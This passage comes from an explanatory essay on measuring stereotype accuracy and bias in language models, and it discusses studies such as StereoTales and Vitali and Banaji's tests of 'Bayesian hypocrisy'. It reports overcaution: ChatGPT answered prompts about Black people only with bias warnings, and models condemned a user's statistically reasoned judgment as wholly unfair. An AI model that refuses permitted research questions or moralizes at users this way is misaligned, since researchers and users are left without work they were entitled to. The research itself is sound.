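To detect these errors, a researcher has to test the model's decisions, for example by giving it applications that differ only in the applicant's group. Also measuring its beliefs helps to find the cause. If the model's estimated shares are accurate but its decisions are unfair, correcting its beliefs won't help.

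### Statements about a group's nature

"Boys don't cry" may mean that boys rarely cry, that not crying is part of their nature, or that they shouldn't cry. *Investigating the cognitive structure of stereotypes* (Hammond and Cimpian, 2017) distinguishes *generic* beliefs, which attribute a feature to a whole group ("men are strong"), from statistical beliefs about how common the feature is, and finds that generic beliefs better predict people's social judgments. Asking only for percentages may therefore miss the part of a stereotype that matters most for how people treat each other.

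People accept some generic statements that are true of only a minority of the group. They agree that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, though few do, and that ducks lay eggs, though males don't. A diagnostic ratio can explain why people accept the statement about mosquitoes, because the virus is even rarer in other insects. It can't explain why they accept the one about ducks if the comparison group is other birds, which also lay eggs.

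Bian and Cimpian use such examples to question whether generic stereotypes can be accurate. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, replies that a mistake about ducks would not be direct evidence about the accuracy of people's beliefs about other people. The objection is fair, but "boys don't cry" is still hard to score. A researcher can ask a language model in separate conversations whether it agrees with the statement and what percentages of boys and girls cry often. If the model agrees but gives similar percentages, the percentages alone would not reveal the stereotype.

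### Hostility and emphasis

A θ of 0.5 means the same degree of exaggeration for dog ownership as for violent crime, although exaggerating a group's violent crime is far more insulting. Judd and Park's design can show whether a model favors one group over another, but only on traits for which true figures exist. It can't measure contempt in the model's wording.

The topics a model brings up can also differ between groups. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to list 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each of 87 social categories, such as engineers, Christians and welfare recipients. They looked for words about *warmth*, meaning friendliness and morality, and *competence*, meaning ability and assertiveness.

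They measured two properties of each list. *Direction* is how high or low the words place the group, so "intelligent" counts as high competence and "unintelligent" as low. *Representativeness* is the share of the words that concern competence, whether high or low. Bordalo and colleagues use the term differently, to mean a true ratio.

The next table shows the results for competence when the researchers used typical surnames instead of category names.

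| Surnames | Direction, from −1 to 1 | Share of words about competence |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.78 | 34% |
| Hispanic | 0.93 | 31% |
| White | 0.88 | 43% |

Hispanic and White surnames have similar directions, so a test of direction alone would find little difference between them. But ChatGPT mentioned competence less often for Hispanic surnames than for White ones. For the category names, direction explained only about 5% of the variation in how often warmth came up and 6% of the variation in how often competence did.

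The researchers also asked ChatGPT how positively American society views each group. Direction explained 14% of the variation in these ratings. Adding representativeness raised the figure to 20%, and allowing the two to interact raised it to 32%, so representativeness provides information that direction doesn't. But the ratings are ChatGPT's estimates of public opinion, so they aren't evidence that the model is hostile. The analysis also leaves out Black people, because ChatGPT answered prompts about them only with warnings about bias.

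### Traits that nobody listed

A researcher who starts from available statistics will test beliefs about age or income and may never test those about health or appearance. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, sorted the characteristics that GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral listed for the same 87 categories. Warmth and competence covered only 54 to 63% of the answers, while a scheme of 14 kinds of content, including health, emotions, appearance and political or religious beliefs, covered 88 to 94%.

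The models mentioned these subjects about as often as people do, with correlations of at least 0.93, but sometimes described them differently. When the subject was how unusual a group is, people mostly described the group as ordinary, while all three models mostly described it as unusual. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2025) added GPT-4.5 and found that the listed characteristics also predicted the stories models told about the groups.

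Stories can reveal unexpected combinations of traits. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three language models then recorded the character's other traits, such as education and religion.

The researchers measured each association by its *lift*, which is a trait's share in stories about a group divided by its share in all the stories compared. Lift is a diagnostic ratio for fictional characters, and it has the same ceiling for large groups. They kept only associations with a lift of at least 2, which is hard to reach for a characteristic with few possible values.

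The researchers found 1,580 associations, and 247 people in the United Kingdom rated how far each one reinforced a harmful stereotype. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All of them gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and 12 made characters in business, finance or law Jewish unusually often. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 99.7% on BBQ.

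About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so a test in English alone would miss many of them. The count also depends on who judges the harm. British raters may not recognize a stereotype that is offensive in India or Ukraine, so Le Jeune and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

*StereoTales* doesn't compare its stories with population data, so it doesn't measure exaggeration. Raters judged whether each pattern was common in reality, but their answers show only what they believed. The list of 19 characteristics was also fixed in advance, so the stories could reveal unexpected pairings but not a trait missing from the list. Open-ended tests and ratios work best in sequence. A researcher can use stories or free lists to find an association, then look up the true shares and ask the model to estimate them.

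### Groups without figures

For many groups, the true shares are unavailable. Few official sources record the occupations of non-binary people, for example, so it is hard to tell how much the models exaggerate their presence in the arts.

Estimates for small groups improve only slowly as surveys get larger. If a group makes up 0.5% of the population, a survey of 10,000 people will include about 50 of its members. For a trait that half of them have, the standard error is about seven percentage points. Combining characteristics causes the same problem for large groups. Dividing 10,000 people by two genders, five age brackets and 20 occupations also leaves an average of 50 in each combination.

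Pooling several years of surveys can provide more respondents if the group hasn't changed much. Otherwise, a measure that needs no population data is better. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used survey questions based on a standard psychological model of how people stereotype groups. Both people and language models gave more negative answers about sexual and gender minorities, and the models also stereotyped these groups in creative writing. Such results can show that a model portrays a group negatively, but not whether the share it states for that group is too high. A θ estimated from well-documented groups can't show this either, because models exaggerate some differences and compress others.

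### Whether an accurate belief can be a bias

One side of this dispute holds that an accurate belief can't be a bias. If stating a real difference counts as bias and denying it is an error, a model has no acceptable answer. StereoSet, for example, penalizes a model for associating Afghanistan with Islam. Accurate group figures are also useful. A doctor who ignores that a disease is more common in one group may miss cases, and a model that omits the difference could contribute to that mistake.

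Others hold that a model with accurate beliefs can still be biased in how it uses them. It would be unfair, for example, for a model to quote correct crime statistics only when a user asks about one particular group. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that even if low income and little education do go together, repeatedly portraying poor characters as poorly educated can reinforce class stigma. Accurate figures may also result from unfair treatment. If airlines long refused to hire women as pilots, a model that used the resulting share of female pilots to assess applicants would help preserve the imbalance.

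These arguments are largely compatible, because the first defends stating accurate shares and the second objects to particular ways of selecting or using them. Calling a correct share accurate and reserving "bias" for its unfair use would be clearer, but people would still disagree about whether a decision-maker with no other information may rely on a group average. That depends on the purpose, the possible harm and the law, and measuring beliefs cannot settle it.

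### Models that condemn a statistical judgment

Vitali and Banaji tested how models judge someone who relies on group averages. In one pilot study, a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and "Person X" said the man was more likely to be a doctor. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet always replied that the two were equally likely, as did 93% of people in the original human study. Participants and models then rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The average rating was 2.3 from people, 1.8 from GPT-4o and 1.0 from Claude.

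In another pilot study, Person X made similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. People were less critical of Person X than they had been when the statement was about doctors, and their ratings for construction workers weren't significantly below the middle of the scale. Both models still gave low ratings for all three occupations. In a third pilot study, respondents could give Person X up to 30 cents. Claude gave 15 cents to a Person X who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors and nothing to one who said the man was more likely. GPT-4o gave about the same amount to both.

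The main test put both tasks in one conversation and compared 840 sessions from each model with responses from 348 people. The models first estimated whether a man or a woman was the pilot when one was a pilot and the other a flight attendant. Both models favored the man more strongly than people did. After some unrelated questions, they rated Person X's statement about the doctors. The median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude.

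Vitali and Banaji call this *Bayesian hypocrisy*, because the models condemned a judgment like their own. They consider the objection that a model may take Person X's statement as a sign of prejudice, but reply that the model still contradicts its earlier judgment, whatever the reason for the low rating.

The models' other answers weaken that reply. In the earlier hospital experiment, their answer was almost always that no nurses perform surgery. If that is right, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, so a man and a woman who have both done so are equally likely to be doctors, and Person X was wrong.

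Person X is easier to defend using the human figures. Many people thought that some nurses perform surgery. If some do, having performed surgery doesn't prove that someone is a doctor, and the larger share of men among doctors can still make the man more likely to be one. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore more justified against many of the people than against the models.

Even so, a mistaken estimate doesn't explain why Claude rated the statement completely unfair or withheld the money. The results for butchers are also harder to explain this way, because people in other jobs carve pigs too. A model could therefore state every share correctly and still accuse a user of prejudice for relying on the same figures. Measuring θ wouldn't reveal this, but asking the model to judge such a user would.

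### Whether "kernel of truth" lends stereotypes authority

A "kernel of truth" means only that a believed difference has the right direction, which a random guess would achieve half the time. Readers could easily take the phrase to mean that the stereotype is mostly right or that the difference is natural, so critics may worry that it makes stereotypes sound respectable. The true share of each group that has a trait doesn't show why the groups differ, and some shares, such as arrest rates, partly reflect how institutions treat the groups.

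Selecting traits can strengthen this impression. Estimates of θ are stable only for traits with a clear true difference between groups, so a study that reports only those traits will make every stereotype appear to have some basis in fact.

Measuring exaggeration does establish errors that, without true figures, would pass as common knowledge. Republicans and Democrats do disagree, but GPT-4 made the gap between them three times too large. The census comparison showed that online images reverse the age difference between men and women in sales.

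This defense is convincing if researchers publish the shares along with θ. If a model's estimate is that 23% of Floridians are elderly and the true figure is 17%, readers can see both the exaggeration and that most Floridians aren't elderly. They can't see either from a θ of 1 alone. Researchers should also report the invented and reversed differences, which have no kernel of truth.
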